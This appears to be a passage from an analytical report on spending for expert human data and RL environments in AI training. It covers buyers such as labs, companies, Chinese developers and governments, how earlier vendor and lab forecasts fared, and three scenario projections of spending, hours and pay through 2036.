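Buyers can also cut back. Palazzolo writes in a newsletter for The Information that labeling companies' customers have sometimes reduced spending and that Scale missed its revenue and profit targets one year. She adds that vendors have responded by looking for customers in new countries and among large ordinary companies.

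### Companies outside the labs

Mercor hopes that such companies will adapt open models, which anyone can download and train further. Foody argues that this takes a fraction of a frontier lab's resources. A company first builds a test of its own work, then trains an open model to do that work more cheaply. Riley says Mercor builds a benchmark for each such customer based on that customer's own standards. Mercor's fundraising documents list the payments company Ramp, the investment firm Blue Owl and the bank Citi as customers. Salesforce and Zoom invested in its November funding round.

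Companies other than AI labs so far provide at most 9 percent of Mercor's revenue, though Mercor expects them to bring in more than the labs by 2028. If one large lab provides 18 percent of Mercor's revenue of about $1.9 billion in 2026, it will pay about $340 million. Replacing that revenue would take about 340 companies, assuming each pays $1 million.

Such customers will probably appear eventually, because even when one model can do a job for thousands of companies, somebody has to write down each company's own rules and exceptions. But the people who know an insurer's unusual way of settling claims already work for the insurer, so it may need software and advice from a vendor but very few outside experts. Employees would then do much of this work, and it would never enter the market for expert feedback.

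Application developers, which build products on other companies' models, can also buy environments or build their own. The software companies Glean, Notion and Cursor were testing vendors or building their own environments in early 2026, according to Wing VC. It expects most other businesses to buy finished agents from specialists. The specialists would use the environments themselves, which would make them the vendors' customers.

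Scale's history suggests that new buyers appear, but not necessarily that the number of buyers grows. Its early revenue came mostly from a few self-driving car developers, such as Tesla, Uber and Waymo. The company then came to rely on a few AI labs.

### Chinese developers

Chinese developers are already substantial buyers. The six largest reportedly spend $500 million a year with American vendors, but that figure is weakly sourced. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two data-labeling entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes, based on market-size estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

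The known sales are much smaller. AfterQuery gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Mercor got about 2 percent of its revenue from them in the second quarter of 2026, which was about $8 million, or $32 million a year. Together these sales are about a sixth of the $500 million, so Surge and others would have to sell the rest. In December Mercor's chief executive said Chinese customers provided less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, according to RB.RU's *AI Billionaires Fall Out over Mercor* (2026), an article in Russian based on Forbes' reporting.

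Mercor nevertheless plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win customers there, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of micro1 and Scale have publicly criticized its sales to China. If the US government restricted such sales, as it does for advanced chips, Mercor would lose little revenue, but AfterQuery, with a run rate of just over $100 million, might lose close to half of its revenue.

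Chinese vendors are also competing for the work. UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating in September to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba leading the round and Tencent taking part. If the deal goes through, other Chinese labs may worry about Alibaba's influence as Google worried about Meta's. Huxiu reports that single orders are now often worth millions or tens of millions of yuan. An order of 10,000 records of real users' work would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million at the prices it gives. But higher spending in China doesn't always mean more expert work, because some buyers want questions that raise their benchmark scores and some sellers pay experts to put their names to synthetic data.

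### Governments

Governments also buy data and testing, but they are a minor part of the market. Scale's $249 million contract with the US Department of Defense is the largest public figure for any vendor discussed here. If the department spent all of it on human data in one year, that would equal about 3 percent of the estimated $8 billion that AI developers will spend in 2026. Large federal contracts usually run for several years and state a maximum, not a guaranteed amount. Spread over five years, the contract would be worth at most $50 million a year, or 0.6 percent of that estimate, and some of the money probably pays for software.

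Public contracts are also poor evidence of prices. A total such as $249 million doesn't show an expert's hourly rate. The US and UK governments publish their larger contracts in searchable databases, but they group purchases into broad categories, such as data processing and IT services, that cover much more than expert evaluation. Neither country seems to have a published total or typical hourly rate for expert feedback. Even complete government records would leave out nearly the whole market, because private labs don't have to publish their contracts.

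The Chinese government promotes expert data annotation more than it buys it. On June 3, 2026, the National Data Administration called for industry experts to do more data annotation, including work on examples for training models to follow instructions. The call may increase the supply of experts for platforms such as Siriser and Xpert, but it doesn't commit the government to buying anything.

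## How earlier forecasts have fared

Labs can move or cancel orders within weeks, and even the companies that place and fill those orders have forecast them badly. Scale AI expected $2 billion of revenue in 2025 and took in about half. OpenAI first expected its data spending to fall every year, then planned to spend far more. We know about most of these forecasts because companies showed them to investors, so they aren't a random sample, and the people who made them had reasons to make their companies look good.

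### OpenAI's falling data budget

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* presents as news that OpenAI will spend $500 million on training data "this year" but only $200 million a year toward the end of the decade. If that were OpenAI's current view, it would be strong evidence that AI feedback is replacing experts.

But the forecast dates from 2024. PC Gamer also gives a $14 billion loss for 2026, total losses of $44 billion through 2028 and a cash burn of $340 million in half a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* gives the same three figures and places the $340 million in the first half of 2024. Weinberg (2024) reported on the documents for The Information on October 9, 2024, in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*. TheWrap's October column *Four Truths About OpenAI's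 Wild Financial Position* lists the $500 million for data among OpenAI's 2024 costs.

OpenAI probably forecast lower data costs because it expected models to generate more of their own training data, as PC Gamer suggests. It also had a motive to make future costs look low, since it sent these projections to investors while raising $6.6 billion. That motive explains little, because saving $300 million on data hardly matters next to the $14 billion profit it forecast for 2029.

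About a year later, OpenAI intended to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030, according to ForkLog's *Office AI*, which retells a report by The Information. The new figure for 2030 is 40 times the old one. If data costs fell steadily in the old forecast, it implied about $420 million for 2025, less than half the new budget.

The later budget lists only experts and environments, but the 2024 figure may include licenses for news archives, which could explain part of the difference. The product had also changed. Barber and Denain trace the demand for environments to o1, which was OpenAI's newest model when investors received the 2024 projections, so those projections are unlikely to have included money for hundreds of copied websites.

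Nobody has published what OpenAI spent in 2025. *The Data Factory*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the chief executive of Labelbox, puts every Western frontier lab's spending above $1 billion a year, which is consistent with the $1 billion figure for OpenAI. Labelbox sells data to these labs. The $8 billion is still a forecast, and reaching it would require growth of 52 percent a year. If five labs each spent $8 billion, the total would be $40 billion, less than half of DePue's $100 billion figure for 2030.

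OpenAI underestimated its other costs too. It got the direction of its training costs right, but it expected to spend $10 billion on training in 2026, and a later projection put the figure at $32 billion. In September 2025 it raised its forecast of spending through 2029 by about $80 billion, to $115 billion (Fortune, 2025). The new total was more than triple the old one, although the forecast for 2025 alone rose by only about 23 percent. Early in 2026 OpenAI added another $111 billion to its expected cash burn, according to The Decoder.

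### Scale AI's two misses

Early in 2024 Scale told prospective investors that its revenue would pass $1 billion that year. It took in about $870 million, according to The Information. In April 2025 it expected $2 billion for 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025) reports, and was discussing a share sale that would value it at $25 billion. The target looked plausible because it was only a third above Scale's run rate at the end of 2024, which was $1.5 billion.

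Scale's actual revenue in 2025 was just under $1 billion, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

The most obvious cause of the shortfall is Meta's purchase of 49 percent of Scale that June, after which Google pulled back. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, so losing all of that spending would explain only a fifth of the shortfall.

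At its December 2024 run rate of $1.5 billion a year, Scale would have billed about $690 million by the middle of June. That would leave only $300 million for the rest of 2025, so monthly billings would have fallen by more than 60 percent. Many other customers probably left too, and it is also likely that December 2024 was an exceptional month and the target was too high from the start, since Scale had already missed its 2024 target without such a deal.

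Demand for human data didn't collapse. Labs were buying more, but from other vendors. Mercor was growing fast, and Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments by January 2026.

The result also lowers the plausible maximum for five large vendors' 2025 billings from $4.5 billion to $3.5 billion, which makes the industry insiders' $10 billion even harder to believe. Scale AI says revenue from its applications business, which builds AI tools for companies and governments, more than doubled during 2025, so its data revenue may well have shrunk. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that Scale cut dozens of jobs in December 2026 from the team that serves frontier labs, though a spokesman said the company was still investing in that business.

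### Forecasts that are harder to check

Wing VC, a venture capital firm, forecast that Anthropic's spending on RL environments would grow three to five times into 2026. Nobody has published the outcome, and the forecast's starting point of "tens of millions" is too vague for a close check. Mercor's revenue is growing about fivefold this year, which makes rapid growth at Anthropic believable, but Mercor sells many other things to many other customers.

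Lu reports that Grand View Research expects the market for data collection and labeling to reach $17.1 billion in 2030. That already looks too low. AI developers' spending alone, about $8 billion in 2026, would reach that figure if it grew 21 percent a year, far slower than it grew in 2026. If Grand View leaves out rubrics and environments, however, its forecast could be right for labeling but useless for predicting spending on expert feedback.

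Zhu and Kang predicted in 2025 that spending on human data would keep growing fast while growth in computing costs might slow. They were right about data spending, but computing budgets grew even faster in 2026, at least if we count more than the final training runs Zhu and Kang had in mind.

Vendors also forecast pay. Labelbox's *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* (July 2025) projected that "elite AI trainers" would earn $150 to $250 an hour within 18 months, or by January 2027. At the time, nearly 10 percent of Labelbox's experts earned more than $120 an hour. The report ends by inviting readers to apply for work at Labelbox, so a high forecast helped with recruiting.

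Some offers are now well above that range, such as the $400 for civil rights attorneys. But according to Lu, Surge AI was already paying medical fellows $250 to $450 in 2025, so the forecast had come true at one vendor around the time Labelbox made it. Because Labelbox didn't define "elite", almost any outcome would fit the forecast. There is no sign of a general move to $150, and the median advertised rate in law, medicine and finance was $80 in December 2026.

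### What Mercor tells investors about 2030

Sacra estimates that Mercor's run rate reached $3 billion in October, already above the $2.8 billion the company forecast for the end of 2026. Mercor would finish the year 7 percent above its forecast if billings stayed flat after October, and 31 percent above if they kept growing at the same pace. The forecast was cautious, since it assumed that monthly growth would fall to a third of its earlier rate. A company raising money has good reason to choose a forecast it can beat. Mercor originally sought $500 million, according to Zhidongxi's summary, and raised $750 million in November.

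The projections to 2030 are much bolder. Mercor told investors that its gross margin would rise from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 percent, and that the share of its revenue from makers of foundation models would fall from 91 percent to less than a third. There is little evidence for either claim yet.

A margin of 56 percent on every contract would cut experts' share of the labs' money to 44 percent, but the two projections probably belong together. Suppose that labs provide exactly a third of revenue in 2030 and that Mercor still earns 33 percent on their work. The margin *m* on everything else then has to satisfy

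(1/3 × 33%) + (2/3 × *m*) = 56%

which gives 67.5 percent. The Decoder puts the average for cloud software startups at 65 percent or more, so Mercor is in effect telling investors that its new customers will buy something close to software. Sacra describes such a product, Mercor Enterprise AI, which records how a company works and turns that into instructions and checks for AI agents. Experts would get about a third of what those customers pay, while their share of the labs' money would stay at two thirds.

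In both cases, experts' share of Mercor's total revenue falls by about a third, so revenue has to grow by 52 percent to keep their combined earnings from Mercor at the current level.

The forecast for the customer mix requires even faster growth. Labs will pay Mercor about $1.7 billion in 2026. If they pay the same in 2030 and make up a third of revenue, other customers would have to pay $3.4 billion, twenty times what they pay now. Their spending would have to more than double every year for four years. Scale's whole applications business, with customers such as Ernst & Young and Cisco, brought in less than $1 billion in 2025. Foody wrote in November that large technology companies, application developers and the Fortune 500 were adopting what Mercor had built for the labs, but gave no sales figures.

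The labs' share can also fall because the labs buy less. If they halved their orders, other customers would need to pay only $1.7 billion for Mercor's forecast to come true, and the experts who now write rubrics for labs would be worse off.

### How wide a ten-year range should be

The last column below divides each outcome by its forecast, so a number above 1 means that the forecast was too low.

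| Forecast | Time ahead | Predicted | Outcome or later figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale's revenue, 2024 | Under 1 year | $1B | $870M | 0.87 |
| Scale's revenue, 2025 | 9 months | $2B | Just under $1B | 0.5 |
| Mercor's run rate, end of 2026 | About 6 months | $2.8B | $3B in October (Sacra's estimate) | 1.07 |
| OpenAI's data budget, 2025 | About 1 year | $420M (interpolated) | $1B planned | 2.4 |
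| Grand View's market, 2026 | About 2 years | $6.2B | $5.6B to $12.3B, AI developers only | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| OpenAI's data budget, 2030 | About 6 years | $200M | $8B, itself a forecast | 40 |

Most of the spending forecasts were too low, while Scale's forecasts of its own revenue were too high. Scale's error in 2025 came largely from labs taking their orders elsewhere. OpenAI's error came mainly from a change in the product.

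Price forecasts have tended to run too high, as Mechanize's did for ordinary RL tasks. If sellers overestimated prices and buyers underestimated spending, both probably underestimated how many items the labs would buy. But there are only a handful of these forecasts, and the prices and budgets come from different companies.

These errors give a rough idea of how uncertain a ten-year forecast is. Forecasts about a year ahead have missed by a factor of about two in either direction. If each year brings a new error of that size, unrelated to the last, the errors partly cancel out and the total grows with the square root of time. After ten years the factor is

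2^√10 ≈ 9

A forecast for the whole market should be more accurate than one for a single company, because orders that move between vendors don't change the total. Grand View's forecast may be off by a factor of two after two years, which works out to a factor of about five after ten. With a central estimate of $50 billion, for example, the range would be $10 billion to $250 billion. The wider factor of about nine would make it about $6 billion to $450 billion.

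Even that range could be too narrow. The same rule gives a factor of 5.5 after six years, while OpenAI's two forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of 40. If a forecaster misses a change in what labs buy, the errors don't cancel out, because every later year is wrong in the same direction.

The next change could just as easily reduce spending on experts. According to ForkLog, a senior OpenAI executive privately expects "the entire economy" to become an "RL machine", in which models learn from recordings of professionals doing their ordinary jobs. Labs would then pay employers or software companies for access to those recordings, and might need far fewer hours from people who write rubrics and tasks for them.

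## A projection of spending and prices to 2036

AI developers will probably spend between $12 billion and $20 billion on human data in 2028. In 2036 they could spend $2 billion or $80 billion, depending mainly on when models can judge professional work as well as specialists do. The projection uses a few simple formulas, so readers can replace any input they disagree with.

### The formulas and the 2026 figures

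One way to estimate spending is to start with the buyers' budgets:

total spending = labs' computing budgets × data ratio + spending by other buyers

where the data ratio is what labs spend on human data per dollar of computing. The other way is to start with the work:

total spending = hours × hourly pay ÷ payout share

For 2026, both should give about $8 billion, the central estimate of total spending.

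OpenAI and Anthropic together are spending about $79 billion on computing this year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives rough estimates of the leading labs' capacity at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI had 1.7 million, Anthropic at least 1 million, xAI 600,000 to 700,000, and the labs inside Google and Meta together about 2.4 million, or 15 percent of the world total. All five therefore had slightly more than twice as much capacity as OpenAI and Anthropic alone, which suggests total spending of about $170 billion in 2026 if they all pay the same per chip. OpenAI and Anthropic have probably grown faster than the others since the end of 2025, so $150 billion is a reasonable round figure for all five.

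Governments and companies other than the labs account for perhaps $0.5 billion of the $8 billion. That leaves $7.5 billion from the labs, or 5 percent of their $150 billion computing budget. An error in the $150 billion would hardly affect the projection, because if the true budget is lower, the percentage is higher by the same factor, and the two errors largely cancel.

OpenAI's figures for 2025 are close to this ratio. Its planned data budget of $1 billion was about 6 percent of the $16 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing. The budget was 3 percent of OpenAI's total costs, which Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* takes from audited accounts.

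The second formula requires hours, which no vendor publishes. For Mercor, total payments to contractors can replace hours times pay. The company paid contractors more than $4 million a day in July 2026, which would be $1.46 billion over a year. Dividing that by a payout share of two thirds gives $2.2 billion, close to the $2 billion run rate the company reported for June.

For the whole market, the hours below are simply chosen to make the total come out right:

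| 2026 | Hours | Average pay | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 40 million | $90 | $3.6B |
| Generalists | 80 million | $20 | $1.6B |
| **Total** | **120 million** | **$43** | **$5.2B** |

At a payout share of 65 percent, $5.2 billion in earnings means $8 billion in spending. The match between the two formulas doesn't confirm the estimate, because of how the hours were chosen. But the hours look plausible, because Mercor probably buys 11 or 12 million hours this year and has about a quarter of the market.

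The projection also assumes that a typical finished task takes five specialist hours today, so its price is 5 × $90 ÷ 0.65 = $690, well within the $200 to $2,000 range that labs and startups have quoted. The payout share stays at 65 percent throughout. Pay and prices are in 2026 dollars, and inflation of 2.5 percent a year would raise the 2036 figures by 28 percent.

### How fast computing budgets can grow

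The labs' plans imply very fast growth until 2030. OpenAI's July 2026 projections put its spending on computing and infrastructure at $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Anthropic has about $448 billion in commitments due before the end of 2030, mostly for infrastructure, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*. Adding Anthropic's spending this year brings the two companies' total to about $1.3 trillion. If they keep their present share of the five labs' computing, the total for all five is about $2.5 trillion.

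They may not spend it all. The $856 billion is 43 percent more than OpenAI had told investors in February, although the two figures may cover different things. *Bernstein: OpenAI's Computing Infrastructure Spending May Reach $614 Billion by 2030* (Yang 2026, in Chinese) reports that an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein counted only the agreements OpenAI has disclosed and arrived at $614 billion through 2030. Construction delays and canceled projects could reduce spending further. Forecasts can also be too low. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80 percent more than it expected (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026).

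Growth has to slow eventually. Epoch AI calculates that if the largest labs keep quadrupling their computing power every year, they will soon use most of the world's AI chips. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Continued quadrupling would require the world to more than double its spending on chips and data centers each year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025) extrapolates the growth in capital raised by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and finds that the three companies would need more than all the world's present wealth by July 2033.

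It is less clear when money will become the limit. Epoch AI reports in *The finances of AI* that five large technology companies were on track to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. But Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

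These are three possible paths for the five labs' computing budgets, with growth rates chosen by judgment:

| Path | Yearly growth to 2028 | 2029 to 2031 | 2032 to 2036 | Budget in 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 15% | 5% | $250B | $390B | $490B |
| Central | 60% | 30% | 10% | $380B | $840B | $1,360B |
| Fast | 80% | 45% | 20% | $490B | $1,480B | $3,690B |

The central path totals $1.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, about a quarter less than the labs' plans imply. By 2036 it reaches 1.2 percent of the world's current economic output. The slow path starts at about the 31 percent annual growth that S&P Global (2026) expects for AI infrastructure revenue, from $228 billion in 2025 to $868 billion in 2030.

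All three scenarios below use the central path. They differ in the data ratio, spending by other buyers and pay for the work. Every figure after 2026 is an assumption or follows from one.

### If data spending keeps pace with computing

In this scenario the ratio stays at 5 percent. Models keep improving, but each improvement opens up work that they still do badly and that only people in the profession know how to do. Foody and DePue both expect roughly this. Foody writes that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. Other buyers spend $1 billion in 2028, $4 billion in 2031 and $12 billion in 2036.

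| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $8B | $20B | $46B | $80B |
| Specialists' hours | 40M | 104M | 221M | 360M |
| Generalists' hours | 80M | 144M | 249M | 260M |
| Generalists' pay | $20 | $18 | $18 | $20 |
| Specialists' average pay | $90 | $100 | $115 | $130 |
| Scarce specialists' pay | $180 | $220 | $280 | $350 |
| Hours per task | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Price per task | $690 | $1,230 | $2,120 | $3,200 |

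At eight hours a week each, it would take about 900,000 scarce specialists, such as senior physicians, to supply 360 million hours a year, compared with 100,000 specialists today. Vendors couldn't find that many among the unemployed and underemployed, so they would have to pay more than specialists earn in their regular jobs.

There is enough untested work to keep experts busy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public tests of AI agents with the government's list of 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs. Only 924 of the tasks have at least five test questions, and 90 percent of working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor, which sells such tests, left out those that models already pass, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest. A gap in testing doesn't mean that models do the work badly or that a lab would pay to test them on it.

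For the ratio to stay at 5 percent, spending on human data would have to grow faster than spending on computing for training. Human data is used mostly for training, while a growing share of computing is used to serve customers. In S&P Global's forecast, training's share of AI infrastructure revenue falls from 56 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2030. If spending on human data grew only as fast as spending on training, its ratio to all computing spending would fall from 5 percent to about 3.5 percent over that period.

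Even so, this scenario gives only about $35 billion in 2030, a third of the $100 billion DePue expects, though his figure also covers licensed archives. To reach $100 billion on the central path, labs would have to spend 15 cents on data for every dollar of computing, three times the current ratio, or other buyers would have to make up the difference. Mercor expects labs to provide only a third of its revenue by 2030. If the same were true of the whole market, labs' spending of $32 billion would imply a total of $97 billion, though much of that would probably pay for software.

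### If AI does the routine work

In this scenario, models take over most comparisons, grading and first drafts, while specialists check the results and write the tasks that models can't yet write. Labs need 80 percent as much human data per dollar of computing in 2028 as they do at the start, 50 percent in 2031 and 30 percent in 2036. Their spending on human data therefore falls from 5 percent of their computing spending to 4, 2.5 and 1.5 percent. Other buyers spend $1 billion, $3 billion and $6 billion on human data in those three years.

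| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $8B | $16B | $24B | $26B |
| Specialists' hours | 40M | 88M | 117M | 107M |
| Generalists' hours | 80M | 130M | 104M | 56M |
| Generalists' pay | $20 | $16 | $15 | $15 |
| Specialists' average pay | $90 | $95 | $120 | $150 |
| Scarce specialists' pay | $180 | $210 | $260 | $320 |
| Hours per task | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Price per task | $690 | $730 | $1,110 | $1,850 |

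OpenAI's plans fit this scenario best. It expected to spend $8 billion on experts and environments in 2030. If its computing budget grows at a steady rate from $50 billion in 2026 and totals $856 billion from 2026 through 2030, it reaches about $370 billion in 2030, and the $8 billion is 2 percent of that. If the total is instead $665 billion, as The Decoder reported early in 2026, the share is 3 percent. Both shares are at most half of the 2025 share. However, the $8 billion is the oldest of these figures, and OpenAI may have raised it since.

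In this projection, specialists' average pay rises by two thirds, mostly because models take over the feedback work that general practitioners and junior lawyers do now, and the more expensive people remain. An ordinary accountant's pay might not rise at all, but scarce specialists get a raise because labs want more of their hours.

Between 2031 and 2036, total spending rises slightly while specialists work fewer hours. A vendor would report record revenue even though a doctor on its platform might get fewer projects.

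### If models need little human judgment

In the last scenario, models judge professional work so well by about 2030 that a lab no longer gets a better model by paying specialists to correct those judgments. Labs still need 60 percent as much human data per dollar of computing in 2028, but only 10 percent in 2031 and 2 percent in 2036. Other buyers never spend as much as $1 billion a year.

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
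|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $8B | $12B | $5B | $2B |
| Specialists' hours | 40M | 69M | 32M | 12M |
| Generalists' hours | 80M | 130M | 46M | 7M |
| Generalists' pay | $20 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Specialists' average pay | $90 | $85 | $80 | $100 |
| Scarce specialists' pay | $180 | $180 | $170 | $150 |
| Hours per task | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Price per task | $690 | $650 | $1,230 | $3,080 |

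The 2 percent comes from an estimate of what thorough testing would cost. The estimate assumes that each of the five labs orders five new test questions a year for every one of the 18,797 tasks in Mercor's map. At $3,080 per question, that costs $290 million per lab and about $1.4 billion for all five, which is 2 percent of what they would spend at today's ratio. Some of the money could go to outside inspectors instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for independent evaluators from several organizations to verify its safety practices and report incidents. These evaluators are more likely to be permanent staff than contractors paid by the hour.

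Spending falls by three quarters, but the price per task more than quadruples because questions that can still reveal a model's mistake take longer to write. Scarce specialists still earn less per hour. If models' judgment in medicine and law becomes as good as that of doctors and lawyers, ordinary jobs in those professions may also pay less, so people would accept less for this work.

Spending still rises until 2028. A vendor's growth over the next two years would therefore be poor evidence against this scenario.

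### How likely each scenario is

A reasonable guess is a 20 percent chance that spending keeps pace with computing, a 45 percent chance that AI does the routine work, and a 35 percent chance that models need little human judgment. The first is the least likely because the ratio of the two seems to have fallen already and would fall further under OpenAI's plans. The third has a high probability because models could improve a great deal in ten years at the present rate of progress.

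Average spending, weighted by these probabilities, is $15 billion in 2028, $22 billion in 2031 and $28 billion in 2036. Despite the rising average, there is a one-in-three chance that the market in 2036 will be much smaller than it is today.

### Which input matters most

The elasticity of demand has had no effect so far, because the scenarios set it at 1, where a change in price leaves spending unchanged. To include it, multiply the labs' spending by

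*q*^(1 − *e*)

where *e* is the elasticity and *q* is the price of a given piece of work relative to 2026. If AI lets specialists produce four times as much per hour by 2036, and their average pay rises from $90 to $150, then *q* is (150 ÷ 90) ÷ 4 = 0.42. The same piece of work costs less than half as much, even though the tasks labs actually buy have become harder and more expensive.

The table starts from the scenario in which AI does the routine work, where spending in 2036 is $26 billion, and changes one input at a time:

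| Input | Lower case | Spending in 2036 | Higher case | Spending in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budgets | Slow path | $13B | Fast path | $61B |
| Data ratio in 2036 | 0.75% | $16B | 3% | $47B |
| Elasticity of demand | 0.5 | $19B | 1.5 | $38B |
| Date models match specialists | 2030 | $2B | After 2036 | $26B |

Spending in 2036 depends most on the date when models match specialists. If that happens in 2035 and demand falls as fast as in the last scenario, spending in 2036 is about $9 billion, close to today's level. Growth in computing has the second-largest effect. Elasticity has the smallest effect on total spending, though it matters more for workers' hours.

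For 2028, by contrast, the total depends more on the path than on the scenario. The slow and fast paths give $11 billion and $20 billion, while moving to the scenario with the least human judgment lowers the total only from $16 billion to $12 billion. The labs' computing budgets are therefore the more useful indicator for the next two years.

The payout share affects workers' earnings but not the labs' spending. If it fell to the 44 percent that Mercor's margin forecast implies, workers would receive $11 billion of the $26 billion in 2036 instead of $17 billion. That reduction of about a third would have to come from fewer hours, lower hourly pay or both.

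### Published forecasts

Market research firms' forecasts for about 2030 differ by a factor of seven. The Business Research Company's *Demand for Data Annotation and Labeling Market* (2026) has the lowest forecast, and *Data Labeling Solutions and Services* (2025), which includes work by customers' own staff, has the highest. Grand View Research's *Data Collection And Labeling Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* and Slator's *Data-for-AI Report*, which also counts licensed data and specialized platforms, fall in between. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of the data annotation industry* covers only the United States.

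| Forecast | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The Business Research Company | 2030 | $8.9B |
| Oxford Economics, US only | 2030 | $10.3B to $19.0B |
| Grand View Research | 2030 | $17.1B |
| Slator | 2031 | $21.5B |
| *Data Labeling Solutions and Services* | 2030 | $63.7B, of which $40.3B in-house |
| DePue | 2030 | Over $100B |
| Little human judgment needed | 2030 | $7B |
| AI does the routine work | 2030 | $21B |
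| Data keeps pace with computing | 2030 | $35B |

Slator's forecast extends furthest, and its figure for 2031 is close to the middle scenario's $24 billion. It starts at $9.3 billion in 2026 and grows 18 percent a year, which would reach $49 billion in 2036 if that rate continued. But Slator leaves out work inside the labs and includes customers in every industry, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

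The Bernstein estimate for computing that Yang reports extends to 2031, when OpenAI's yearly spending under its disclosed agreements would peak at $184 billion. The peak doesn't imply that OpenAI will need less computing afterward, since it will presumably sign more agreements.

Forecasters have also tried to predict when general AI will arrive, which would probably bring models that match specialists at judging. Heninger and Kidd collected three of these predictions. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company announces general AI in July 2027. The forecast on the site Metaculus was July 2033, and a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. All three are from 2025 or earlier, before much of the recent progress. General AI also requires more than judging does, because a model may be able to grade a tax return before it can do everything else an accountant does.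 If models matched specialists in July 2033, projected spending in 2036 would be between $2 billion and $9 billion.

### Why the range widens after 2030

In 2028, spending in the highest scenario is 1.7 times spending in the lowest. That ratio grows to nine in 2031 and 40 in 2036. Until about 2030, the labs' budgets are partly set by signed contracts, and even a large improvement in models would take time to change what the labs order. Few published plans go beyond then, and small differences in growth compound. Over the last five years of the projection, growth of 20 percent a year multiplies a budget by 2.5, while growth of 5 percent a year multiplies it by less than 1.3.

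The inputs can also change together. If computing follows the fast path and data keeps pace with it, spending in 2036 is almost $200 billion. If computing follows the slow path and models need little human judgment, it is about $1 billion. Judging by the errors in earlier forecasts, a ten-year projection could be off by a factor of about nine in either direction, so the middle scenario's $26 billion could be between $3 billion and $230 billion.

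Some combinations are more likely than others. Models that no longer need specialists could earn their developers much more money, which would pay for the fast path. The labs would then have the largest computing budgets in the table and spend only a tiny fraction as much on human data.
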